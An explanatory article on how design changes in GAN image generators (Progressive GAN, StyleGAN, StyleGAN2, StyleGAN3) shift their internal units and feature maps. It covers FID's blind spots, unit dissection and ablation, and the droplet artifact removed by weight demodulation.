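# How architecture changes alter the internal representations of generative image models, and how to detect it

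## What happens inside an image generator, and when two generators differ inside

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, and sometimes a label or a sentence as well, into a picture. Engineers usually compare generators by their pictures, using a score called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It estimates how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, and lower is better. Generators with nearly equal scores can still work differently inside. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) compared two NVIDIA designs, StyleGAN2 and its successor StyleGAN3, on 70,000 photographs of faces. StyleGAN2, with one change to its input, scored 3.79, and the two versions of StyleGAN3 scored 3.67 and 3.66. But when the team looked at pictures of the internal signals, they saw that some of StyleGAN3's signals carry position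 in the offset of a wave, which they did not see in StyleGAN2.

### From random numbers to a picture

StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks that engineers train against each other. The generator makes images. The discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real. Each network contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps. Engineers don't decide what a particular weight or layer should do. Training determines how the generator divides up the work, so researchers have to examine the trained network to learn this.

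The generator's input is a list of random numbers called the latent vector. In the StyleGAN family it has 512 entries, while a 1024×1024 colour image has about 3.1 million values, so the network has to expand its input several thousandfold. It does this in layers, each of which produces a stack of grids, one per channel. The grid that one channel produces for one image is a feature map. The same channel considered over all positions and all images is a unit. If a channel takes high values wherever a tree stands across many church pictures, a researcher can say that this unit tracks trees.

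Most layers here are convolutions. To compute one number in a new feature map, a convolution takes a small patch, often 3×3, at the same spot in every incoming map, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. It uses the same weights at every position. The network then applies a fixed function called a nonlinearity, which for instance leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Without it, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum. Between some layers the network upsamples, doubling the height and width of the grid and filling in the new points from their neighbours. Layers on coarse grids can therefore determine only the broad layout, and later layers must add the detail. At the end the network combines its feature maps into three channels, for red, green and blue.

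### The StyleGAN2 generator

In a traditional generator, the latent vector enters at the first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced the first StyleGAN, which instead uses a separate eight-layer mapping network to convert the random vector z into another vector of 512 numbers, w. StyleGAN2 does the same. The mapping network helps when the training data lacks some combinations of features. If the photographs include no long-haired men, for example, the path from z to visible features has to bend around that combination, because z is drawn from a fixed bell curve with no gap in it. The distribution of w isn't fixed, so this bending can happen in the mapping network.

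The synthesis network, which makes the image, starts from a 4×4×512 block of numbers that is learned in training and is the same for every image. Replacing the usual input with this constant barely changed the FID on faces (4.85 before, 4.88 after), although only the settings of the network's layers then varied from image to image. For a 1024×1024 image, the network has one layer at 4×4 and two at each later resolution, with the grid doubling in width and height each time.

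Those settings reach the layers through modulated convolutions, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced with StyleGAN2 in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. At each layer, a small learned transformation turns w into one scale per incoming channel. The layer multiplies its weights for channel i by the scale s_i, so a scale of 2 doubles that feature map's contribution to the sums that follow. It then divides the weights for each output channel by their overall size to keep the signal from growing or fading from layer to layer.

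The last input to each layer is noise, a grid of independent random values, one per pixel, which the layer multiplies by a learned factor and adds to its feature maps. When Karras and colleagues redrew only this noise in the first StyleGAN, individual hairs moved while identity and pose stayed the same. Without any noise, the images looked featureless and painted.

This design gives researchers several places to steer or study the network, called latent spaces. Z is the space of the random vectors, W the space of the vectors that leave the mapping network, and S, or StyleSpace, the space of all the per-channel scales. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted 9,088 scales in a 1024×1024 StyleGAN2, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the conversion to colour. To find which space best separates attributes such as smiling and grey hair, they generated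 500,000 faces, labelled them with 40 pretrained classifiers, kept the 31 attributes that occurred often enough, and measured how far each dimension captured a single attribute (disentanglement, with a maximum of 1). Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and S 0.75. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map scales consistently affected one region of the picture, and four of them controlled whether the ear shows, its shape and whether it has an earring. The disentanglement scores cover only attributes the classifiers could recognise, but the ordering of the spaces is clear.

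### What FID measures and what it misses

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID as a way to evaluate GANs, and *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes how to compute it. Inception-V3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, processes both the real and the generated images, and its next-to-last layer produces 2,048 numbers for each image. For each set of images, one calculates the average of these numbers and their covariance, which records how they vary individually and together. The average and covariance define a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions for each set, and FID is a distance between the two curves. It increases with the gap between the averages and the mismatch between the covariances.

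FID misses any difference between image sets that leaves the average and covariance of their features unchanged. *What FID Hides* (2026) took 512 small images of noise and adjusted their pixels until the average and covariance matched those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise but scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs held back for comparison. Real images do not score zero here because the sample is so small. No ordinary training run would produce such a set, so the experiment proves that FID can fail this way but gives little evidence of how often it does so with generators.

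In a more natural case, the StyleGAN2 paper by Karras and colleagues compares two cat generators with the same FID, 8.53, and nearly the same scores on two companion measures, although one draws cat-shaped animals more often. They suspect that FID doesn't reflect the difference because it uses Inception features, and classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than shape. The two generators did differ in perceptual path length, which measures how much the image changes when the latent vector changes slightly. It was 924 for the worse generator and 387 for the better one.

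FID has begun to lose its usefulness for comparing recent models. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the best generators now beat real validation photographs on FID, even though their images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones and score well behind them when several other feature networks replace Inception. FID can also misrank models. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that it rates diffusion models lower on faces than human viewers do. FID remains in use because it still tracks human judgement of fidelity reasonably well in many comparisons and takes little compute.

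Better image scores would not solve the puzzle of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, though, because scores like FID are computed only from finished images. If two generators produced exactly the same images through different internal computations, they would correctly get the same score on any such metric.

### Diffusion models and transformers

Most leading image generators today are diffusion models rather than GANs. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and runs one network many times, removing some of the noise each time. To train it, engineers add noise to real images and have the network estimate the added noise. For years the usual network was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again, with direct links between layers of equal size. Anyone who studies its feature maps has to say which denoising step they come from, because the same unit can behave differently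 at early and late steps.

A transformer cuts the image, or a compressed version of it, into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's list with information from all the other patches, in proportions that the network computes from the patches' contents. Unlike convolution, attention has no built-in neighbourhood, so engineers have to supply each patch's position as extra input. A diffusion transformer is a diffusion model that uses a transformer as its denoiser. Transformers also have feature maps. When the lists are laid back on the image grid, the first number from every list forms one map, the second forms another, and so on.

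### The same content in a different code

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) splits a generator at a chosen layer. The part before the layer turns the latent vector z into activations, r = h(z), and the part after it turns the activations into the image, x = f(r). Since f computes the image from r alone, r must contain information about everything visible in x. If the image shows a door, the useful question is therefore how the layer encodes the door, for example in a few units that could be switched off or spread over hundreds.

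The argument holds exactly for the GANs that Bau and colleagues studied, in which everything passes through each layer in turn. It needs a small amendment for StyleGAN2, because the later layers receive their own scales and noise, and the final picture is a sum of colour images, one from each resolution. A single late layer in StyleGAN2 therefore holds most of the picture, and the rest comes from these other inputs.

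Two generators can encode the same content differently. Suppose each has a layer with two channels that encode the horizontal position u of a face, from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right. Generator A sets the channels to u and 1−u, while generator B sets them to cos(πu) and sin(πu).

| Position of the face (u) | Channels in A | Channels in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.71 |
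| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |

In both generators, the pair of channels fully determines the face's position. A uses a magnitude code, in which signal strength matters, and the first channel gives the position. B uses a phase code, in which the two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle and the point's angle gives the position. The circle's radius is always 1, so it carries no information. Doubling both channels in B doesn't change the angle, so the face stays where it was, but doubling them in A doubles the position reading. Setting B's second channel to zero puts the point on the horizontal axis, which moves the face to one edge of the picture. Setting A's second channel to zero doesn't affect a later layer that reads the first channel.

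Changing the next layer's weights can't remove the difference between A and B, because A's five points lie on a straight line and B's lie on a half-circle, and rotating, stretching or shifting a straight line only gives another straight line. Many other differences between networks are much less interesting because different weights can undo them. If A's two channels are swapped, a later layer with its weights swapped to match produces the same picture. If the pair is instead rotated by 45 degrees, the second channel becomes 0.71 for every face and the first runs from −0.71 to 0.71. The layer then looks very different to someone inspecting one unit at a time, but the next layer can still undo the rotation.

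Rotating a layer's activations matters a great deal to someone looking for a unit that tracks trees, since it can spread that unit's signal over many channels, but it matters less for similarity scores that compare whole layers, many of which are designed to be unaffected by rotation.

Chance also makes networks differ. Training begins from random weights, so two runs of the same design on the same data end with different weights and perhaps different units. The size of this difference is called the seed baseline. Suppose some measure puts StyleGAN2 and a new design 0.40 apart. If two StyleGAN2 runs are 0.38 apart on the same measure at the same layer, the new architecture accounts for almost none of the difference. If they are 0.05 apart, it accounts for much of it. One pair of runs gives a rough baseline, and several pairs give a better one. Repeating a measurement on one trained model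 doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. Karras and colleagues, for example, computed each StyleGAN2 metric ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results, which reduces only the measurement noise.

### Reasons to look inside

Measuring a generator's internals can sometimes explain a fault in its images. While developing StyleGAN2, the same team measured how much each resolution contributed to the final image and found that the 1024×1024 layers contributed far less than expected. The generated images confirmed this, as they resembled sharpened 512×512 images. Doubling the number of feature maps in the high-resolution layers increased those layers' contribution, and the FID on faces fell from 3.31 to 2.84.

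Other faults give testers no such clue. In 2021 Chris Olah, who works on reverse engineering neural networks, wrote part of a call for AI safety proposals for the funder Open Philanthropy. He separated known safety problems, which testing can catch, from "the things we didn't think to test for", and asked for methods that would let auditors find the latter by examining the network itself. His example was CLIP, a model that links images and text. Researchers had found neurons in it related to religion, mental health and pregnancy, whereas most work on bias looks at race and gender. A change in a generator's internal representation that leaves its pictures as good as before is a harmless example of the same problem, and researchers can study it with access to the full network.

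Architecture changes can also break tools that people have built on a model's internals. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues, 2022) tried the StyleGAN2 toolkit on StyleGAN3. W had become more entangled. On faces in standard position its disentanglement score was 0.47, against 0.54 in StyleGAN2, and edits there tended to change the background along with the expression. Existing methods for training encoders, networks that find the latent vector behind a given photograph, reconstructed tilted or off-centre faces poorly, though such faces are also harder data. Editing in S still worked, with a disentanglement score of 0.89 against StyleGAN2's 0.75. The published table gives one value per design and no comparison across training seeds, so the small drop in W could partly be chance, but the failed edits and reconstructions were visible in the images.

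## Progressive GAN: counting the units that match objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues studied generators of the Progressive GAN design, from which StyleGAN was later developed. They wanted to know whether a generator that draws trees and doors has particular units for those objects, and whether those units cause the objects to appear. They knew of no earlier systematic analysis of the internal representations of GANs. In one part of the study they applied the same measurement to three generators of different design, an early attempt to find out how a design change affects a generator's units.

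Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, trained their GANs in stages. The generator and discriminator both start with 4×4 images and gain layers for 8×8, 16×16 and higher resolutions during training. The latent vector enters only at the first layer, so the activations of any one layer determine the whole image. The method for matching units to objects relies on this. Bau's team studied scene generators trained on LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories such as bedrooms, kitchens and churches.

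### Matching a unit to an object

Unit 65 in the third layer of a generator of dining rooms produces an 8×8 feature map for each 256×256-pixel picture. Bau and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the picture, choose a threshold, and make a mask of the pixels where the map exceeds it. A segmentation network, trained on labelled photographs to tell which pixels show which object, then marks the pixels of the generated picture that show a table.

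If the unit tracks tables, the two masks should cover much the same pixels. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the unit's mask has 300 pixels, the table mask has 400, and they share 200. Together they cover 300 + 400 − 200 = 500 pixels, so the IoU is 200/500 = 0.4. Identical masks score 1 and masks that don't touch score 0. Over many pictures the formula is

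IoU(u, c) = E_z |(r_u↑ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E_z |(r_u↑ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

where r_u↑ is the enlarged map of unit u, t the threshold, s_c(x) the segmentation mask for concept c in picture x, ∧ means "both", ∨ means "at least one", and E_z is the average over random latent vectors. The threshold is different for each pair of unit and concept. Bau and colleagues pick the value at which the unit's mask gives the most information about the segmentation mask, using a separate set of pictures so that the score doesn't benefit from the tuning.

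Each unit gets the label of the concept with which it has the highest IoU. The concepts include 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The team also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so a unit can match the bottom of a bed, for example. Unit 65 has an IoU of 0.34 with tables, and the tables under its mask differ in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so it doesn't just match one texture.

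A unit counts as a match if its IoU is above 0.05 and its mask agrees with the segmentation on more than 75% of pixels. These criteria are lenient. Two masks of 1,000 pixels each pass the IoU test if they share 96 pixels, and a unit can easily pass the second test for any object that fills little of the picture. But an 8×8 grid can't trace the outline of a table, so even a unit that accurately tracked tables would have an IoU well below 1.

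The number of matches depends heavily on the layer. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, reports that in a generator of living rooms only 2 of 512 units matched anything in layer 1, compared with 245 of 512 in layer 4, 116 of 256 in layer 7 and 38 of 128 in layer 10. The late layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours. A comparison between two designs therefore has to use the same layer in both, and it could still mislead if one design performs the same step a layer earlier than the other.

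### Switching units off and on

A unit whose map overlaps with trees might only be correlated with them, without causing them to appear. To test for causation, Bau and colleagues change activations while the generator runs and examine the resulting image. Ablation sets chosen units to zero, and insertion sets them to a high constant, the average value they take where the object is present. The other units keep their values, and the later layers run as usual.

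The average causal effect compares the two resulting pictures. If x_i is the picture after insertion and x_a the picture after ablation, the effect of a set of units U on concept c is

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

with the average taken over latent vectors and positions. The team divides the result by how common the object normally is, so that rare and common objects are comparable. Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, 30% with the units forced on and 5% with the units forced off. The difference is 0.25, and dividing by 0.20 gives an effect of 1.25.

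Most objects depend on more than one unit, and there are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Bau and colleagues avoid searching these combinations by giving each unit a coefficient between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (fully forced). They adjust all the coefficients together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that keeps most of them low, and then keep the 20 units with the highest coefficients. The coefficients start in proportion to the units' IoU scores.

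Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, reported that ablating 20 tree units in a generator of churches removed more than half of the tree pixels. The buildings remained, and parts that the trees had hidden became visible. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units could erase most people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, and the team guessed that a generator must include objects that appear in nearly every training photograph.

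Bau and colleagues also tried to insert doors into pictures of churches by forcing the same 20 door units to the same values at one position after another. Doors appeared on buildings, each with a size, style and orientation that suited its wall, but nothing visible happened in the sky or on trees. Changing the units at layer 4 changed the activations of later layers in both cases, but by less where no door appeared. The later layers can therefore cancel what layer 4 encodes, though Bau and colleagues could not explain how. They also built the method into GAN Paint, an online tool in which each button, such as "door" or "brick", switches a set of 20 units.

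These experiments show that a matched unit can help draw the object. They also show that a unit's label alone doesn't prove it does, since a layer may hold a strong "door" signal that never produces a door. The comparison of the three generator designs, however, used only the number of units that overlap with objects in each, so it doesn't show whether the generators use those units in the same way.

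### Three variants of one design

All three generators drew bedrooms. The first was a baseline Progressive GAN. The second added minibatch standard deviation, and the third added pixelwise normalisation on top of that.

GAN generators often produce only some of the variety in the training data, and minibatch standard deviation addresses this fault. The discriminator processes images in small groups called minibatches. Near the end of the network, an extra step computes how much each activation varies across the group, averages these values into one number, and passes it on as an additional feature map. If the generator's bedrooms are too alike, the number is too low, and the discriminator can use it to recognise them as generated. Training then pushes the generator towards more variety. This step is only in the discriminator, which engineers discard after training, so it adds nothing to the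 generator's own layers.

The generator uses pixelwise normalisation. After each convolution, it divides the values of all channels at each position by the square root of their mean square. With two channels at 3 and 4, the mean square is 12.5 and its root is about 3.54, so the values become 0.85 and 1.13. This keeps the ratio between the channels but removes their overall strength. Karras and colleagues introduced it to stop signals from growing out of control during training, and were surprised that such a strong constraint did no apparent harm.

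Bau and colleagues dissected layer 4 of each generator. The table gives their counts of matching units and each generator's sliced Wasserstein distance (SWD), which measures image quality by comparing small patches of generated and real images at several resolutions. A lower SWD is better.

| Bedroom generator, layer 4 (512 units) | Baseline | + minibatch standard deviation | + pixelwise normalisation |
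|---|---|---|---|
| SWD | 7.60 | 6.48 | 4.01 |
| Units matching objects | 74 | 55 | 82 |
| Units matching parts | 84 | 128 | 128 |
| Units matching materials | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| All matching units | 167 | 189 | 226 |
| Different concepts matched | 24 | 34 | 33 |
| Best IoU for "bed" | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Best IoU for "window" | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

According to the published summary, the first change, made to the discriminator, raised the number of concept types by more than 40%, and the second raised the number of matching units by 19%. The first change took the number of types from 24 to 34 but the number of units only from 167 to 189, or 13%. The second took the units from 189 to 226 while the types fell by one. In the first step, units for whole objects also fell from 74 to 55 while units for parts rose from 84 to 128, and the best bed unit got worse. If the numbers can be trusted, the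 change to the discriminator made the generator's units more varied and more specialised in parts of objects.

There are good reasons to doubt the numbers, or at least the explanation for them. The three SWD scores are identical to scores that Karras and colleagues published for bedroom generators in 2017, and Bau's team took its models from that work, so these are very probably the same networks. Karras and colleagues had switched on their changes one after another, and several changes lie between the generators that Bau's team compared:

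| Change, in order | SWD on bedrooms |
|---|---|
| Progressive growing (the dissected baseline) | 7.60 |
| Minibatch cut from 64 images to 16 | 49.52 |
| New training settings, older normalisation layers removed | 6.54 |
| Minibatch standard deviation (the second dissected generator) | 6.48 |
| Equalized learning rate | 4.02 |
| Pixelwise normalisation (the third dissected generator) | 4.01 |

Minibatch standard deviation on its own moved the score from 6.54 to 6.48, and pixelwise normalisation moved it from 4.02 to 4.01. Nearly all of the second improvement came with the equalized learning rate, which rescales the weights so that all layers learn at a similar speed. One of the normalisation layers removed between the first and second generators was in the generator itself. If these are the same networks, the first comparison does not isolate a change outside the generator, and neither percentage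 measures the effect of the feature usually credited with it. The extra concepts may still have come from minibatch standard deviation, because a feature can change the units without changing the score, but the published counts are not enough to tell.

The generators were also not fully trained. For this series, Karras and colleagues used a deliberately small network and stopped training after the discriminator had seen 10 million real images. In a separate experiment, Bau and colleagues dissected a bedroom generator at several points during training and found that the number of matching units, the number of concepts and the average IoU all rose. A design that learns faster would therefore have more matching units than a slower one at a fixed stopping point, even if both ended up with the same units after full training.

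Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Both papers present one trained network per variant, so they don't show how much the counts vary between runs of the same design. As a rough guide, if each of the 512 units matched some concept independently with a probability of 35%, two runs of the same design would differ by about 12 matching units on average, and by more than 30 about once in twenty comparisons. Chance could easily produce the first gap in the counts, 22 units, but would produce the second, 37 units, much less often. The units of one network develop together, though, so the real spread between runs may be much larger. Until someone trains each design several times, the comparison is a good demonstration of how to look for a shift but weak evidence that these particular changes caused one.

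Bau and colleagues also remark that the number of interpretable units rises as image quality improves. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only three networks. Part of the increase could come from the measurement, because the segmentation network learned from photographs and makes mistakes on distorted images. In bedroom images from an older, worse GAN, it labelled some units "sky", "ground" and "building", and most of these labels disappeared when the team excluded the units that were most active in unrealistic images. Better images are easier to segment, so some of the difference in unit counts between two generators may come from how accurately their images are segmented.

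### Units that cause visible faults

The most practical use of dissection was repairing generated images. Some bedroom pictures had obvious blemishes, and Bau and colleagues suspected that particular units caused them. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, a person looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that activated the unit most, and flagged the unit if those pictures had noticeable faults. Finding 20 such units took about ten minutes.

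Ablating these 20 units cut the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters comparing pictures before and after ablation preferred the repaired version in 72.4% of cases, against 49.9% for the random ablation. The improvement therefore clearly depends on which units are ablated. The team computed the FID on 10,000 pictures selected because they strongly activated the faulty units, so 43.16 describes the generator at its worst, and the gain over its ordinary output is probably smaller. The 2019 account gives different values for the same test, with the FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11 and raters preferring the repair in 79.0% of cases. Bau and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the relative drop in FID is similar, at 39% in the 2019 account and 37% in the other.

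The team also tried to find the faulty units automatically. For each unit, they generated 200,000 images, took the 10,000 that activated it most, and computed an FID for those. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had flagged, where chance would give fewer than one. Ablating the units with the worst scores also improved the images. Both the manual and automatic procedures detect only faults that are visible in the images. A unit whose role changes between architectures while the images stay equally good would get a normal score.

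### What the list of concepts leaves out

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the units of a living-room generator. Each of the 512 units in layer 4 received between five and nine descriptions of one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". Dissection produced confident labels for 154 of these 201 units. Of those labels, 104 matched the word people used, and most of the others differed only in how specific they were ("ottoman" where a person wrote "sofa"). A second group of raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate.

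All five errors arose because people saw only a unit's top 20 images, while the method counted activations over 1,000 images and found a different concept dominant. In one case, people labeled a unit "sofa" and the method labeled it "ceiling". The method arguably had better evidence in that case, and when it does label a unit, the label is generally sound.

Dissection gave no label to the other 47 units, almost a quarter of those that people could name. One of them fired consistently on white letterbox bars, the stripes at the top and bottom of some pictures. The segmentation network had no category for letterbox bars, so dissection could not match the unit. If a change of architecture moved units from sofas to letterbox bars, the count of matching units would fall, and a reader might conclude that the new generator had less internal structure when it only had a different kind.

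In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues reduced the problem by scoring units against a longer list of 1,825 concepts, including colours. They also replaced the tuned threshold with a single rule that defines a unit's mask as the top 1% of its activations. In a generator of kitchens, layer 5 had the most matches, with 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, 1 for a material and 6 for colours. But the new rule favours small things over large ones, because a mask that covers 1% of all pixels can score at most 0.05 against a concept that covers 20% of them, even if the mask lies entirely inside the concept. Counts from 2018 and 2020 are therefore not comparable, and a comparison of two generators needs the same concepts, threshold rule and cut-off for both.

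Lengthening the list doesn't help with content that is spread over several units. One unit in the kitchen generator matched windows, and its peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture contained a large window. But the generator also drew windows when this unit's activation was low, so other units must carry some of that information. If a new design spread the information more evenly over 50 channels, each channel might fall below the cut-off even though the layer encoded windows as well as before. Sparse autoencoders try to get around this by learning their own features from whole layers. Thresholding also assumes that high activation marks where an object is, so it would probably misread the wave-like maps of StyleGAN3, keeping the crests and discarding the offset that carries the position.

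## From StyleGAN to StyleGAN2: a normalisation step and the spike that got around it

The first StyleGAN kept the staged training of Progressive GAN but replaced pixelwise normalisation with instance normalisation. Its images showed a new fault, round blobs that look like water droplets. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues traced the blobs to the new normalisation step. Even when an image had no obvious droplet, the feature maps behind it contained one. The droplet appeared at a resolution of about 64×64, was present in every feature map from there on, and became stronger at each higher resolution.

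In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) compared single pixels in the feature maps of one generated face and found that values inside the blob were about ten times as large as values on the face. It is puzzling that the blob survives training, because a discriminator should easily learn to spot a mark that appears in so many generated images, and training should then remove it. Karras and colleagues suggested that it survives because it lets the generator control something that instance normalisation would otherwise take away.

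### What instance normalisation removes

Instance normalisation treats each feature map of each image separately. The network computes the mean μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x) of the map's values over all positions, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Whatever came in, the map now has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. StyleGAN then multiplies the map by a scale σ_y and adds an offset μ_y, both computed from the vector w:

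AdaIN(x) = σ_y · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ_y

AdaIN stands for adaptive instance normalisation. StyleGAN lets users feed one w to the coarse layers and another to the fine ones, which is called style mixing. StyleGAN needs the normalisation because a style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more. Unless the normalisation cancels this amplification for each image, the following layers receive signals at scales they can't process properly.

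The drawback is that the network loses the maps' relative strengths. Suppose a convolution produces one map with values around 1 and another with values around 2. After normalisation both have values around 1, and later layers can't recover the difference. The scale σ_y can set a new strength, but it depends only on w, not on the convolution's output.

### How a spike restores it

A single very large value changes this. In a 64×64 map where half of the 4,096 values are +1 and half are −1, the background has amplitude 1. Replacing one value with a spike of height h changes the standard deviation to √(1 + h²/4096), if we ignore a tiny shift in the mean, and the network divides every value in the map by this standard deviation.

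| Height of the spike | Standard deviation of the map | Background after normalisation | Spike after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no spike | 1 | 1 | – |
| 64 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45 |
| 640 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 64 |

Normalisation brings the background to 1 unless the map contains a spike, in which case the spike's height sets the level of everything else. If the spike has the same height in every map, differences in strength between maps are preserved. For example, if two maps have backgrounds of 1 and 2 and each contains a spike of 640, normalisation brings the backgrounds to about 0.10 and 0.20, so the second is still twice as strong as the first.

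Karras and colleagues proposed that the droplet lets the generator get around the normalisation step. A small spot of high values dominates the feature map's statistics, which gives the generator control over the strength of the signal everywhere else. The spot becomes a visible blob in some of the finished images.

### Testing the explanation

There is strong evidence for the first part of the explanation, that instance normalisation causes the droplets. When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation step, the droplets disappeared. Tan and colleagues undid the changes between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN one at a time, retraining on faces. The droplets remained when they removed the mapping network, the noise, the blurring or the style scales, when they restored the traditional input, and when they trained on a different set of faces. Only restoring pixelwise normalisation removed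 them, though the faces looked worse. Pixelwise normalisation treats each position separately, so a spike in one corner doesn't affect the rest of the map.

The second part, that the spike carries signal strength, is still a hypothesis. The best evidence for it is that in perhaps 0.1% of StyleGAN images the droplet doesn't form, and these images are badly corrupted. Karras and colleagues traced one of them through the layers and compared it with a good image. At 64×64 the two looked alike. At 128×128 the droplet was missing from the bad image, and its facial features were stronger in the normalised map. At 256×256 the values overshot, and several stray droplets formed at later resolutions. This matches the arithmetic, in which a background that should come out at 0.10 comes out at 1 without the spike. But some earlier fault could have caused both the missing droplet and the corruption. A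 more direct test would be to change the height of the spike in a good image and check whether the rest of the map changes by the predicted amount.

Tan and colleagues instead argued that the blob starts by accident, when random noise inputs give a few pixels high values in some channel and normalisation then enlarges them. If a region covers a fraction α of the map and everything else is near zero, the region's average value after normalisation is about √((1−α)/α). One pixel in a 64×64 map reaches about 64, while a face feature covering a quarter of the map reaches only about 1.7. When they kept the latent vector fixed and redrew the noise, the blob moved and the face hardly changed.

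Their own retraining experiment weakens this account, because the generator retrained without noise still produced blobs, although noise can influence where they appear. They also switched off single units in a noise-free generator, using the method Bau's team had used for trees and doors. Ablating one unit at 8×8 moved the blob to another place, and ablating the strongest unit at the new place moved it again. At 128×128, the same operation changed only the blob's colour or texture. The network therefore fixes the position early, and by 128×128 the blob has spread over many channels. The blob moved instead of disappearing, which fits the idea that the generator needs a spike somewhere.

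The two accounts are compatible, because a spot could begin as an accident that normalisation enlarges, and later layers could then learn to depend on it. The rare broken images show that the trained generator depends on the spike, but they don't show how it arose in training.

### Weight demodulation

The repair in StyleGAN2 estimates how strong each output map should be and never measures the map itself. This is the division step of the modulated convolution described earlier. If s_i is the scale for incoming channel i, and w_ijk is the weight that connects it to output channel j at position k of the patch, the layer uses

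w″_ijk = s_i w_ijk / √(Σ_i,k (s_i w_ijk)² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the incoming maps were independent of one another and each had a standard deviation of 1, the output would have a standard deviation equal to the square root, so dividing by it brings the output back to 1. Karras and colleagues call this step demodulation.

If an output channel has two incoming weights, 3 and 4, the divisor is 5 and the weights become 0.6 and 0.8. If the style scales the first incoming channel by 10, the weights are 30 and 4, the divisor is about 30.3, and the weights become 0.99 and 0.13. The style has changed the balance between the incoming channels, as intended, but the expected strength of the output is the same. The divisor depends only on the weights and the style, so a spike in a feature map can't change it. If an incoming map is twice as strong as usual,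 its contribution to the output is also twice as strong, so a spike is unnecessary.

The droplets disappeared from both the images and the feature maps. Deleting the normalisation would also have removed them and slightly improved the FID, but users would have lost control over separate scales. With demodulation, the FID went from 4.40 to 4.39 on faces and from 3.27 to 3.04 on cars. These figures also reflect smaller changes made in the same step, such as moving the noise and offsets outside the part of the layer that the style controls. On faces, the FID barely changed even though the redesign removed a large anomaly from every feature map above a certain resolution.

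### Teeth that stay in place

The second fault was easiest to see in motion. When a generated face turned, the teeth stayed aligned with the camera instead of the head. Eyes and teeth stayed in one place and then jumped to another when they should have moved smoothly.

Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing for the tendency of details to settle at preferred positions. During this staged training, each resolution is temporarily the final output, so its layers learn to produce the finest detail their grid can hold. They still produce very fine detail after training adds larger resolutions and they become intermediate layers. Such detail is hard to move by a fraction of a grid step, so it settles at those positions.

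The team supported this with pictures of activations, which showed much more fine detail in the intermediate layers of StyleGAN than in those of StyleGAN2. But the two generators also differ in normalisation, network size and training penalties, so the pictures can't isolate the effect of growing, and the explanation of how growing causes the fault is still a conjecture.

The replacement trains the whole network at full resolution from the start. The generator produces a colour image at each resolution and adds these images together, a design called output skips. The discriminator has residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. To choose this pair, the team trained all nine combinations of three generators and three discriminators without progressive growing. The table shows some of these runs beside the main series, all trained on faces.

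| Generator trained on faces | FID | Perceptual path length |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 |
| Demodulation and smoothness penalties added, still with growing | 4.34 | 122.5 |
| No growing, original networks | 4.32 | 265 |
| No growing, output skips in the generator only | 4.33 | 169 |
| No growing, residual discriminator only | 3.58 | 269 |
| No growing, both new networks | 3.31 | 124.5 |

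Without progressive growing, the original networks had almost the same FID but more than twice the path length. The improvements came from the new networks, with the residual discriminator lowering the FID and the output skips lowering the path length. The learning-rate schedule also changed when growing was removed, so even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of growing.

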